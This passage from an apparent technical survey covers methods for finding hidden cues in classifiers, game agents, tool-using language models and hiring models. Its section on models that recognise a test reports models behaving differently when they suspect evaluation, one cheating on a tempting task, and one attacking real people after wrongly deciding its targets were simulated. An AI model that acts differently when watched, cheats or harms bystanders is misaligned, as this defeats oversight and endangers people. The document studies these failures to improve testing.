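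Kang, Erginbas and colleagues proved that, for *n* inputs and *K* nonzero Möbius terms scattered at random, their method needs a number of queries proportional to *Kn*. If no interaction involves more than *t* inputs, a version of it needs a number proportional to *Kt* log *n*. They borrowed from group testing, which pools samples from many people so that a single test can screen them all. The method is sensitive to noise because a Möbius term for *k* words combines 2^*k* scores with alternating signs, so independent errors grow by a factor of 2^(*k*/2), or 32 for ten words. The 2024 paper includes a version designed to tolerate noise, but Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that the Möbius approach fails in practice for this reason.

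The SPEX method uses the Fourier expansion, which does not magnify errors. It chooses groups of masks so that each calculation returns the sum of many Fourier weights. If few weights are large, some sums contain only one large weight. SPEX then repeats the measurements with certain words switched between visible and hidden. Each switch either reverses the sign of the large weight or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words belong to the interaction. The pattern of signs works like a message in an error-correcting code, and a standard decoder uses it to identify the words in the interaction. SPEX subtracts that interaction from the sums, which may leave another sum with only one large weight, and repeats the process.

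The number of masks grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The table shows results for a small sentiment classifier and for Llama-3.2-3B, a language model that answered questions about text. Accuracy is the share of the score's variation on new random masks that each method predicted. The last column gives the best method that scores words or sentences individually.

| Task and parts hidden | Queries per input | SPEX | Best single-part method |
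|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions across articles, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions on one passage, 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Interactions clearly matter in the film reviews. In the last row, SPEX hardly improves on single words and leaves half the variation unexplained, so there is little reason to trust the interactions it lists there.

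The researchers also applied SPEX to wrong answers. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was rolling away from the people. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the mistake, which may mean that it was responding to the familiar puzzle. A smaller Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time, and SPEX attributed the errors partly to an irrelevant last sentence about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This result is stronger evidence than the list of interactions because the deletion tests the cue directly.

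*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many queries. The method hides words at random, trains a set of decision trees to predict the scores, and extracts the interactions from the trees. For 100 words, it used about 1,300 to 5,300 queries. The saving relies on the further assumption that strong interactions contain smaller ones that are also strong. In samples from a sentiment task and an image captioning task, more than 80% of the sets left after dropping one word from a strong interaction were also strong.

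The agreement rule violates this assumption because its only interaction is a pair, and neither cue has any effect on average. A decision tree grows by choosing the word that best separates high scores from low ones, and neither word in the pair separates them alone. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees perform poorly in simulations with ten random five-word interactions and no smaller ones. A tester who suspects such a rule is better off using SPEX, despite the extra computation.

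### How safe is the assumption of sparsity?

Two studies support the idea that few interactions matter in ordinary text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions reproduced a language model's scores on masked inputs with very little error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found a similar pattern in eleven models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. But 20 words have more than a million possible combinations, so 3% can still mean more than 30,000 interactions.

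The theory behind these results is less reassuring for someone looking for a hidden trigger, because it applies only to networks that do not rely on interactions among very many inputs. This excludes the 20-feature trigger. Testing a method's accuracy on random masks would not reveal that it had missed the trigger either. If the trigger survives in one mask in a million, a method can ignore it completely and still predict nearly all the variation in the score.

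SPEX and ProxySPEX also explain one input at a time. They can show how the words in a prompt combine, but not how the model would respond to a word that isn't in it.

### Choosing each stimulus after seeing the last answer

SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, and Kang, Butler and colleagues suggest that choosing them adaptively could save queries. To find the 20-pixel trigger, for example, the tester can start from a picture that sets it off and hide half the pixels, then hide more or fewer depending on the system's response, until the search isolates one necessary pixel. Each search takes about 10 queries, so finding all 20 pixels takes about 200 instead of 784.

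The search assumes that hiding more of the picture never restores a lost response. This assumption fails if the system responds when two parts are both visible or both hidden. If both parts lie in the same half of the picture, hiding that half leaves the response unchanged, and the tester wrongly concludes that nothing in it matters.

Adaptive choice also helps much less before the tester has found an input that sets off the trigger. If the system outputs only its answer, each failed attempt rules out only one arrangement of the 20 pixels. Even a tester who knew which pixels mattered would need about 524,000 attempts on average. But if the system also outputs a score that rises a little with every correct pixel, the tester can change one pixel at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and find the trigger within 785 queries.

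## Do artificial stimuli change the behaviour being tested?

A tester who covers most of a picture, or fills it with noise, learns how a system handles pictures altered in that way. The result can be accurate and still give a wrong idea of how the system handles ordinary pictures. More trials don't correct this, because they only measure the response to the altered pictures more precisely.

### Fat or thin?

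The clearest human evidence comes from an experiment by Murray and Gold, who showed people four discs, each with a notch cut out. When the notches face inwards, people see an illusory square whose edges seem to continue across the gaps between the discs. Turning each disc slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and people had to say which it was. In a second, "fragmented" version, all the notches pointed down and to the right, so no square appeared and people had to judge the discs themselves.

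Gold, Murray and colleagues had already studied this task with added noise in *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours* (2000). For the illusory square, their three observers used one or two whole vertical sides, including the gaps. For the fragmented version, each used the edges of a single disc. Murray later found the single-disc strategy in five more people.

For the bubbles experiment, Murray and Gold recruited three students who did not know its purpose. Each completed two or three sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second through small windows, 30 on average. The computer adjusted the number of windows to keep accuracy near 71%. In the fragmented version, all three students used two or three discs. With the illusory square, one student used only one disc, whereas everyone in the noise experiments had used at least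 one whole side.

The maps were bound to differ somewhat, because a bubbles map can't show the empty gaps. Murray and Gold therefore put the noise results into their formula for bubbles maps, to calculate the map that observers would have produced if their strategy hadn't changed. The calculated map for the fragmented version showed one disc, while the students' maps showed several. This is probably because the windows often hid a student's preferred disc, so the student used whichever one was visible. Averaged over many trials, these choices look like a habit of using several discs at once.

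Only three students did the bubbles experiment, and none of them had done the noise experiments, but the contrast is still hard to attribute to chance. If the method had no effect on whether people used one disc or several, the chance that the three people who used several would be exactly the three who saw bubbles is 1 in 165. The discs also turned much further in the bubbles experiment (10 degrees instead of 1.75), but Murray had obtained the single-disc result with noise at angles of up to 8 degrees.

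### Does one safe task make a method safe?

Added noise might have been the method that changed people's strategy. Murray and Gold think this unlikely, partly because human vision always contains internal noise, so extra noise makes the task harder without making it a different kind of task. Their best argument concerns the contrast energy *E* that a picture needs for people to reach a fixed accuracy. In practically every task where researchers have measured it, including fat or thin, *E* rises in a straight line with the power of the added noise:

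*E* = *k*(*N*_e + *N*_i),

where *N*_e is the power of the external noise and *N*_i that of the internal noise. For a linear observer, the slope *k* is proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the correlation between the observer's template and the ideal one. If people switched to a better or worse template as the noise grew, the line would bend. The argument has a gap, because a switch between two equally good templates, such as from the left side of the square to the right, would leave the line straight.

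Gosselin and Schyns replied with experiments on face identification. According to Murray and Gold's summary, Gosselin and Schyns found that people used roughly similar strategies with bubbles and with added noise. They also found that the energy a complete face needs falls linearly as the number of windows increases, and took this as a sign that people's strategy stayed constant. They argued that bubbles are disruptive only if they are too large, and that people are used to seeing partly hidden objects.

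In their rejoinder, Murray and Gold object that Gosselin and Schyns miscalculated the classification image by assuming a single template in a task with many possible faces. They also point out that the second experiment used 400 to 700 tiny windows, while earlier bubbles experiments used about 25 larger ones. With hundreds of tiny windows, part of every feature is visible on every trial, which removes the reason to switch. Partly hidden objects are usually blocked by one large object in front, not by a surface with 25 small holes.

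Their main point is that the illusory square shows bubbles sometimes change the strategy, and that a task where they don't change it cannot prove they are safe in general. That is correct, but one counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. It is most likely in tasks where any one of several features would be enough and people normally use only some of them.

Conrey and Gold (2009), in *Pattern recognition in correlated and uncorrelated noise*, showed that the kind of noise matters too. Four people judged the tilt of striped patches and identified simple solid objects. Compared with an ideal observer, they used the information about twice as efficiently in one type of smooth noise as in white noise, and their classification images suggested that they had changed strategy. Two of the four were the study's authors, and the classification images, which are linear, did not fully account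 for anyone's performance. Still, an experimenter who switches to smooth noise to save trials may measure a different strategy from the one people use in white noise.

### One network, different cues

Although an image classifier doesn't change its strategy during a test, the same weights can make different cues matter in different pictures.

Suppose a classifier answers "dog" if it detects either floppy ears or a date stamp. In a whole photograph that contains both, removing the stamp doesn't change the answer. If a bubbles mask hides the ears on half the trials, the answer depends on the stamp in those trials, and the stamp appears clearly in the map. The map is accurate for the masked pictures, but it includes a cue that makes no difference in the whole photograph.

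Pure noise can produce the opposite error. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is

*s* = max(0, *a* + *c* − 3),

where *a* measures how strongly the network detects an animal and *c* is the change in brightness of the corner. Many networks contain units of this form, which stay at zero until their input is large enough. In a dog photograph, let *a* be 4. If noise changes *c* with a standard deviation of 0.5, the corner affects the score on about 98% of trials. In pure noise there is no animal, so *a* is about 0 and *c* has to exceed 3, which is six standard deviations and happens about once in a billion trials. Averaging pure noise would leave the corner blank, although the network uses it in almost every dog photograph.

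A label for pure noise is also hard to interpret because most classifiers can't answer "none of these". They are trained to label photographs correctly, and how they label noise is left to chance. This may be one reason the maps Borji and Lin obtained from noise had so little influence on how their network classified real digits. The patches they planted did show up in the noise maps, presumably because those networks responded to a patch whether or not a digit was present. A strong spot in a noise map is therefore worth following up, but a blank area doesn't rule out a cue.

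### How much noise can a classifier take?

*Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) compared 20 people with eight image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2015. The researchers mixed noise into 800 photographs from 16 categories, on a scale from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the photograph). The table shows the point on this scale at which accuracy reached 50%, so a lower number means better tolerance of noise.

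| | White noise | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Classifiers | 0.535 | 0.446 |

The classifiers were as accurate as people on clean photographs but much worse in noise. Seven of the eight had more trouble with white noise than with smooth noise, the reverse of the human pattern. This surprised the researchers because averaging neighbouring pixels would remove much of the white noise and keep the object. At levels of 0.5 or below in white noise, the classifiers gave a few labels, such as "hare", "cat" and "couch", far too often.

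Jang and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of each picture they had relied on, and used a white-box attribution method to find the parts that mattered to one of the classifiers, VGG-19. The two sets of parts agreed well at levels of 0.8 and above. In heavier noise, only a version of VGG-19 trained on noisy pictures still matched people reliably. This suggests that noise changes which parts the ordinary version uses, although the attribution method may be less accurate in noise.

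The version trained on both clean and noisy pictures tolerated noise better than all 20 people, so the weakness came from the training, not the network's design. But a tester can't solve the problem by retraining, because that produces a new policy, which may rely on different cues from the one under test.

These thresholds may not apply to current classifiers, which are often trained differently. But noise can affect newer models in other ways. The internal features of DINO models, for example, show a spatial pattern even when the input is pure noise. A tester can measure a system's tolerance by adding noise at several levels to ordinary pictures and recording the level at which accuracy starts to fall. The tester can also make classification images at two noise levels. For a linear observer, the two images have the same pattern, so a difference larger than sampling error means that the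 noise is changing which pixels matter.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can also find signs of a test in an input that looks natural. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

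A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates a model's ability to recognise a test from the consistency of its behaviour in and out of tests. Anthropic's audit used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that Anthropic published little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

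*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this directly on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task designed to tempt the model into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, which stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. This counterfactual edit shows that stimulus probing can measure a model's reliance on a statement that a test is under way, just as it can for any other cue. The evidence is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

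A model can also be wrong about being tested. During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who were not involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its remarks about being in a test therefore do not reliably explain why it acted as it did.

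### What this means for a test of one ordinary cue

Take the language model that recommends an applicant in 60% of runs under one name and 50% under another. If it treats a share *q* of the runs as a test, whichever name appears, the difference a tester expects to measure is

*D* = *q* · *D*_test + (1 − *q*) · *D*_ordinary,

where *D*_test and *D*_ordinary are the effects of the name when the model does and does not treat the input as a test. If recognising a test makes the model more generous to both names equally, the two effects are the same and the comparison is still valid. Such a model would have misleading recommendation rates but a correct difference between them.

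The worst case is a model that ignores the name whenever it suspects a test. If *q* were 0.96, the 10-point difference would shrink to 0.4 points. Detecting it would take about 240,000 runs per name instead of nearly 400, so almost any tester would conclude that the name had no effect.

The 96% comes from evaluations of alignment, and there is little reason to expect a value that high here. A plain résumé with an ordinary name shows far fewer signs of being a test than a scenario built to tempt a model. The model also cannot notice that a tester is comparing names, provided that each run starts a new conversation with no memory of the others. The larger danger is that one input in a pair looks more artificial than the other, perhaps because its name is a common placeholder. The edit then changes how artificial the input looks as well as the name.

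A tester can check whether awareness of a test changes the effect of the name by running both names with and without a line that announces a test. Detecting a 10-point change in that effect takes nearly 800 runs for each of the four versions, about four times the total for the original comparison. If the announcement removes the effect, a test without the announcement may also understate it. Finding no difference gives only limited reassurance, because the model may have suspected a test even without the announcement.

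### Keeping the stimuli ordinary

The simplest way to stay close to ordinary pictures is to add weak noise to real ones, or to multiply their pixels by it, as Murray and Gold suggest. Weaker noise can require more trials, depending on what the tester can read from the system. If the tester can read only the label, and a picture lies 1.5 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary between two labels, halving the noise puts the boundary three standard deviations away. A noiseless linear observer then needs about 18 times as many trials for an equally good map. If the tester can read an exact score, weaker noise requires no extra trials for such an observer. If the score contains internal noise much larger than the effect of the added noise, halving the added noise quadruples the number of trials needed. Weak noise also can't add a cue such as a date stamp to a picture that lacks one.

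An image generator can make larger changes, such as adding a stamp, ageing a face or replacing a background, and the result can still look natural. But someone has to build or choose the generator and check its output, since it may change other features along with the intended one. It may also never produce a cue that was rare in its training data. *The dual nature of the human face* describes a simpler way to make variants. After an experiment with 50 bubbles per face, the researchers used the resulting maps to vary the visible information more subtly. Most of each face stayed visible, so they could check whether the first results also held when people could process the face as a whole.

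When the tester already suspects a particular cue, such as a name, editing real cases is usually the better choice. A tester can take résumés that the system would receive anyway, keep the usual instructions and change only the name. Comparing each résumé with its edited copy also removes the variation between applicants, so the test needs fewer runs. The main difficulties are getting access to private documents and checking that each edited case is still plausible.

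Results from any kind of stimulus should predict something about unaltered inputs. Suppose tests with noise suggest that a classifier treats date stamps as evidence for "dog". Among 10,000 ordinary cat photographs, perhaps 100 have a stamp. If the classifier usually mislabels 5% of cats, and the tester's estimate implies a rate of 25% for cats with stamps, it should mislabel about 25 of the 100 rather than five. The check requires only 10,000 runs and the work of finding the stamps. It can't replace the experiment, though, because the stamped photographs may differ from the rest in other ways.

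## How are hidden cues found in agents that act over time?

Unlike an image classifier, a game-playing agent helps determine its own inputs, because each action changes the next frame. This can create correlations that nobody built into the game.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023). In one of their tests, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the entrance of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It sees the signal only once but can remember it. A trained agent takes the upper route after green and the lower route after purple. From then on, its location reveals the colour, so it no longer has to remember the signal.

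The researchers trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience, then tested them in a maze where a patch of ice pushed them from one route to the other. The agents could no longer choose the right goal. Their reward on the icy maze rose early in training but fell once they settled on fixed routes, while their reward on the ordinary maze stayed high. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones during training prevented this decline, but random noise was not enough in another maze. The mazes are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the problem occurs in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five other studies that report evidence of it.

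The maze also shows why delayed effects are hard to interpret. Changing the signal at the entrance changes which goal the agent reaches eight steps later. A tester who looks only at the goal would correctly conclude that the agent relies on the signal, but might wrongly assume that it remembers the signal throughout the maze. The tester has to push the agent off its route to discover that, after the first move, it chooses each move based on its location.

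### Frozen frames and whole episodes

In a *frame-level* test, the tester edits a saved frame and compares the agent's choice of action on the two versions. Everything that happened earlier stays the same, so any difference beyond the agent's own randomness must come from the edit. The test needs only two runs of the network, but it doesn't show whether the changed action matters later in the game. Many Atari agents receive the last four frames together, so the tester has to edit all four consistently or an object will seem to jump.

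In an *episode-level* test, the agent plays a whole game in an altered environment, and the tester compares its score with its score in the original. This shows whether a cue affects the result, but doesn't separate the cue's immediate effect from everything that follows. If an edit changes the action in one frame out of a hundred, the chance that a 1,000-frame game contains no changed action is less than 1 in 20,000. After the first changed action, the two games contain different frames.

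*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes edits to pixels from edits to the state of the game. Blurring part of a frame produces a picture the game could never draw. If the tester instead moves an object in the game's memory, the game draws a consistent picture. But the edit may change more than the tester intended. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy.

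### What the Pong maps showed

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a frame-level test to make *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of a frame that influence an agent. They blurred one small region at a time and calculated

*S* = ½ Σ_*a* (*z_a* − *z′_a*)²,

where *z_a* is the network's score for action *a* on the original frame and *z′_a* is its score on the blurred one. A tester who can read these scores needs no other access to the network.

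Their Pong agent beat the computer-controlled opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But in the maps, as the ball approached, the agent's own paddle was salient and almost nothing else was, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent exploited the game's predictability with a precise series of moves and had overfitted to this opponent.

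The ball may also have been missing from the map because the agent had a memory. The blur affected only the current frame, so an agent that tracked the ball could still have relied on information from earlier frames and produced the same map.

Delfosse and colleagues made maps for other Pong agents, the ones that followed the opponent's paddle, and found that the ball and both paddles were salient. An agent that played sensibly could produce a similar map. It might read the ball's height directly and look at the opponent's paddle in order to aim past it. Another agent might infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and use the ball's horizontal position to time its shot. Blurring any of the three objects would change both agents' action scores, so both maps would have three bright spots. A map shows where a change affects the agent, but not which property of the object the agent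 uses or for what purpose.

Comparing the brightness of the spots does not answer the question either, because a blur nearly erases a tiny ball but only softens a long paddle. Squaring the differences also removes the direction of the effect.

Maps work better when the cue occupies its own part of the image. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make. They trained some agents to imitate the expert with these hints and others with random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested. Among 31 students who watched videos of two Breakout agents, the maps reduced the share who judged the hint-reading agent more robust from 48% to 26%.

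### Separating the ball from the paddle

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tests Pong agents by hiding the opponent, which goes on playing. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when either side reaches 21. On the original game, ordinary PPO agents scored 16.4 on average and the researchers' transparent agents scored 17.2. With the opponent hidden, both fell to about −20.7, the score of random play. In one frame, a PPO agent chose the correct move when the opponent was visible but moved down and away from the ball's path when the opponent was hidden.

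To test whether the game is simply harder when the opponent is invisible, Delfosse and colleagues trained new transparent agents without the opponent's position in their inputs. These agents scored 17.5 on the original game and could also play the hidden version, so an agent doesn't need to see the opponent to play well.

Another possibility is that the networks fail on any picture with a missing object. Freezing the opponent is a better test of reliance because its paddle stays visible. The game's source code is proprietary, so Blüml and colleagues altered the running game's memory. Whenever the ball moved towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the paddle stayed where it had last hit the ball. The table shows scores for six agents, named after the algorithms that trained them.

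| Agent | Original game | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

PPO lost about 85% of its advantage over random play, which scores −20.7, and IMPALA lost about 10%, a drop small enough to be chance. IMPALA differed from the other agents in both its network and its training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these protected it. Blüml and colleagues also tested people, who did better against the frozen opponent than against the original one, so the agents' losses do not come from the game being harder.

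These results show that five of the six agents relied on the opponent's movement, but not that those agents ignored the ball. A tester could check whether they did by hiding the ball and leaving the opponent visible.

Delaying the opponent would be a more precise test, though neither study reports scores for it. Suppose the ball moves vertically by two pixels per frame. Delaying the opponent by five more frames would put its paddle ten pixels behind its usual position. The agent's paddle extends eight pixels above and below its center, so an agent that copies the opponent's height would miss the ball by about two pixels. With a delay of two frames, the same agent would be only four pixels off and would still hit the ball. Neither delay would affect an agent that tracks the ball. If scores fell at the predicted delay, that would be strong evidence that the agent copies the opponent's paddle.

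### How much weight does each cue carry?

Hiding or freezing the opponent shows that its paddle matters, but not how much it matters compared with the ball. To measure this, a tester can generate frames with the ball and both paddles at random, independent heights. The tester records the agent's action *A* as +1 for up and −1 for down, and fits the regression

*A* = *w_b* *b* + *w_e* *e* + *w_p* *p* + *c*,

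where *b*, *e* and *p* are the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's paddle, each scaled to variance 1, and *c* is a constant. As with random noise in pictures, independence makes each weight equal to the covariance between its cue and the action. An agent that follows the ball will have a large positive *w_b*, a *w_e* near zero and a negative *w_p*, because it moves up when the ball is above its own paddle. For an agent that copies the opponent, *w_b* and *w_e* change places.

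With 10,000 random frames, the standard error of each weight is at most about 0.01. With 10,000 independent observations from ordinary play, it could be 0.11 for the ball and the opponent's paddle, because their heights are strongly correlated. The real error from ordinary play would probably be larger, because neighbouring frames are similar.

For an agent that receives four frames at once, the tester also has to randomise the ball's speed and direction and draw four frames that match that motion. The regression should include the height where the ball will arrive, since a good player aims for that rather than the ball's current height. It may also need separate weights for frames where the ball is invisible, because the ball flickers on screen. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this flickering is why agents learned to use the opponent's paddle.

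Dillies and colleagues show that a regression fitted to ordinary play can produce the wrong rule. They tried to recover the rules of Pong from the game's memory, using about 8,000 steps of human play. In the rule their regression produced, the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. This matches the vast majority of steps, but the real rule compares the heights of the paddle and the ball. They propose changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the paddle's movement changes with it.

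A tester can also break the link for whole games. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast reimplementation of Atari games, includes a version of Pong in which the opponent moves at random, so its paddle no longer reveals the ball's height. The agent still influences where the ball goes.

### Testing other stories about game agents

Researchers have often used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour without testing those explanations experimentally. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

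The team tested three explanations themselves, using versions of Atari games whose state they could edit. In Breakout, where a player knocks bricks out of a wall, a gap in the wall was highly salient, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, so its salience depended on its position as well as its presence. In Amidar, a maze game, enemies close to the player seemed more salient, but the researchers found almost no relationship between distance and salience, either when they measured it or when they moved the enemies. These experiments undermine the explanations based on the maps, but they measured changes in salience and not in actions, so an agent might still avoid nearby enemies.

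Another Amidar experiment did measure behaviour. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, although a person doesn't need it to choose a path. The researchers replaced the score with random numbers, reset it from time to time, fixed it at one value or made it count down. All four changes reduced the agent's reward over 1,000 steps, usually because it died earlier. The agent therefore relied on the score, perhaps to time a memorised route, since the game always runs the same way. The saliency maps barely changed even when the reward fell sharply, so the salience of the score did not reliably indicate how much each change would harm the agent.

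HackAtari, Blüml and colleagues' collection of altered games, allows episode-level tests on a larger scale, with more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The researchers tested agents on 17 of the games, with 30 episodes per version. Most changes should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. About 130 people tried one variation each, covering 15 games, and their average scores rose on 13 of them. The table gives some of the agents' scores.

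| Game and change | PPO, before → after | IMPALA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's figure turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, all bricks turned red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Fishing Derby, fish on different sides | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

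IMPALA's resistance in Pong did not carry over to most games, and its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that people played. The two Breakout changes show how comparing edits can narrow down a cue. PPO depended on the appearance of the paddle and ball but not on that of the bricks. PPO received greyscale images, so it was affected by the change in brightness, not colour. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar comparison. It recolours the bricks in one edit and the score display and the wall above in the other, so that both edits change about the same number of pixels.

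Blüml and colleagues take the drops as evidence that agents consistently learn shortcuts. This is convincing for Pong, where other experiments identify the cue, but a lower score alone can have other causes. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey but can earn more points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys removes the agent's main source of points, so a score of zero shows that it had learned to pursue the wrong goal, but not which visual cue it used.

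### Agents that choose tools

Language models that use tools also act over time, because the result of a web search becomes part of the model's next input. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant text in a prompt can make such a model choose the wrong tool. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer.

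In each training run, the researchers planted one cue in every factual question and in none of the mathematics problems. The cue was a line naming a web index as the source, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to mark the final answer with a pair of tags. In a paired test, they then gave the trained agent mathematics problems with and without the cue and counted how often it searched the web.

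| Planted cue | Harder problems, without → with cue | School problems, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The cues changed the search rate by at most 0.4 percentage points before training and by at most 1.8 points after training without a planted cue, so the link came mainly from the training data. The web index line raised searches on school problems by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so a tester who checked only the final answers could easily have missed this effect.

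Planting code-related cues in the mathematics problems had little effect on the agent's use of Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only when the agent learns to use the tool well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-related cues planted in the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. It is less certain that skill matters, because the experiment compares only two tasks, which differ in many other ways.

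The researchers also varied how consistently the answer-format instruction appeared with factual questions. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on mathematics problems.

| Training examples with the cue that were factual questions | Harder problems | School problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
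| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappeared below 80%. Each row comes from a single training run with one cue and one small model, so the threshold could be different elsewhere, and repeated runs might show a more gradual decline. The researchers also removed the shortcut without making the cue less reliable, by having another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducting half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. With this penalty, none of the three cues raised the search rate by more than 0.3 points.

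## How are cues tested in language models?

Words can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. There are no intermediate names between "Emily" and "Lakisha", for example, and replacing words at random soon turns a résumé into gibberish. A tester could add Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, but this requires white-box access, and the result doesn't correspond to any actual text. Hiding random words, as SPEX does, only tests words already in the text.

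Testers therefore rewrite the text, some by applying fixed rules. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) took questions that invite a prejudiced answer and reworded them in six ways, for example by swapping the order of two social groups or by first calling the question hypothetical. Six models gave 5% to 26% more biased answers to the reworded questions. The rules vary the wording around a question, so they can reveal that a model relies on the wording, but not which facts about a person it relies on.

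### The same case with and without the cue

Testers check the effect of a particular fact by running the same case with and without it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a typical design, with 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real jobs. The applicants in each pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, and differ only in whether their names suggest a Black or a White person.

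Many tests change several cues together, so they can't show which one a model responded to. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés that differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive words such as "decisive" or "empathetic". They asked five models to estimate a salary in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. They then used four of the models and 300 résumés to vary the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. The words had a detectable effect in all eight combinations, but the name, title and pronouns had one in only four, so the applicant's stated gender did not explain the whole gap.

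The tester should also present the two versions in separate conversations. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked models to rank applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. The instructions allowed ties, and the models ranked the applications equal every time. The models also did this when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties did not show whether race affected their judgments.

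When the output is a yes-or-no decision, the standard analysis is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the pairs where the decision flips. Let *b* be the number of cases that the model accepts only with the cue, and *c* the number it accepts only without it. If the cue has no effect, a flip is equally likely in either direction, and the quantity

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose that 101 of 1,000 pairs flip, 69 in favour of the cue and 32 against it. The quantity is then 37²/101, or about 13.6, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 experiments.

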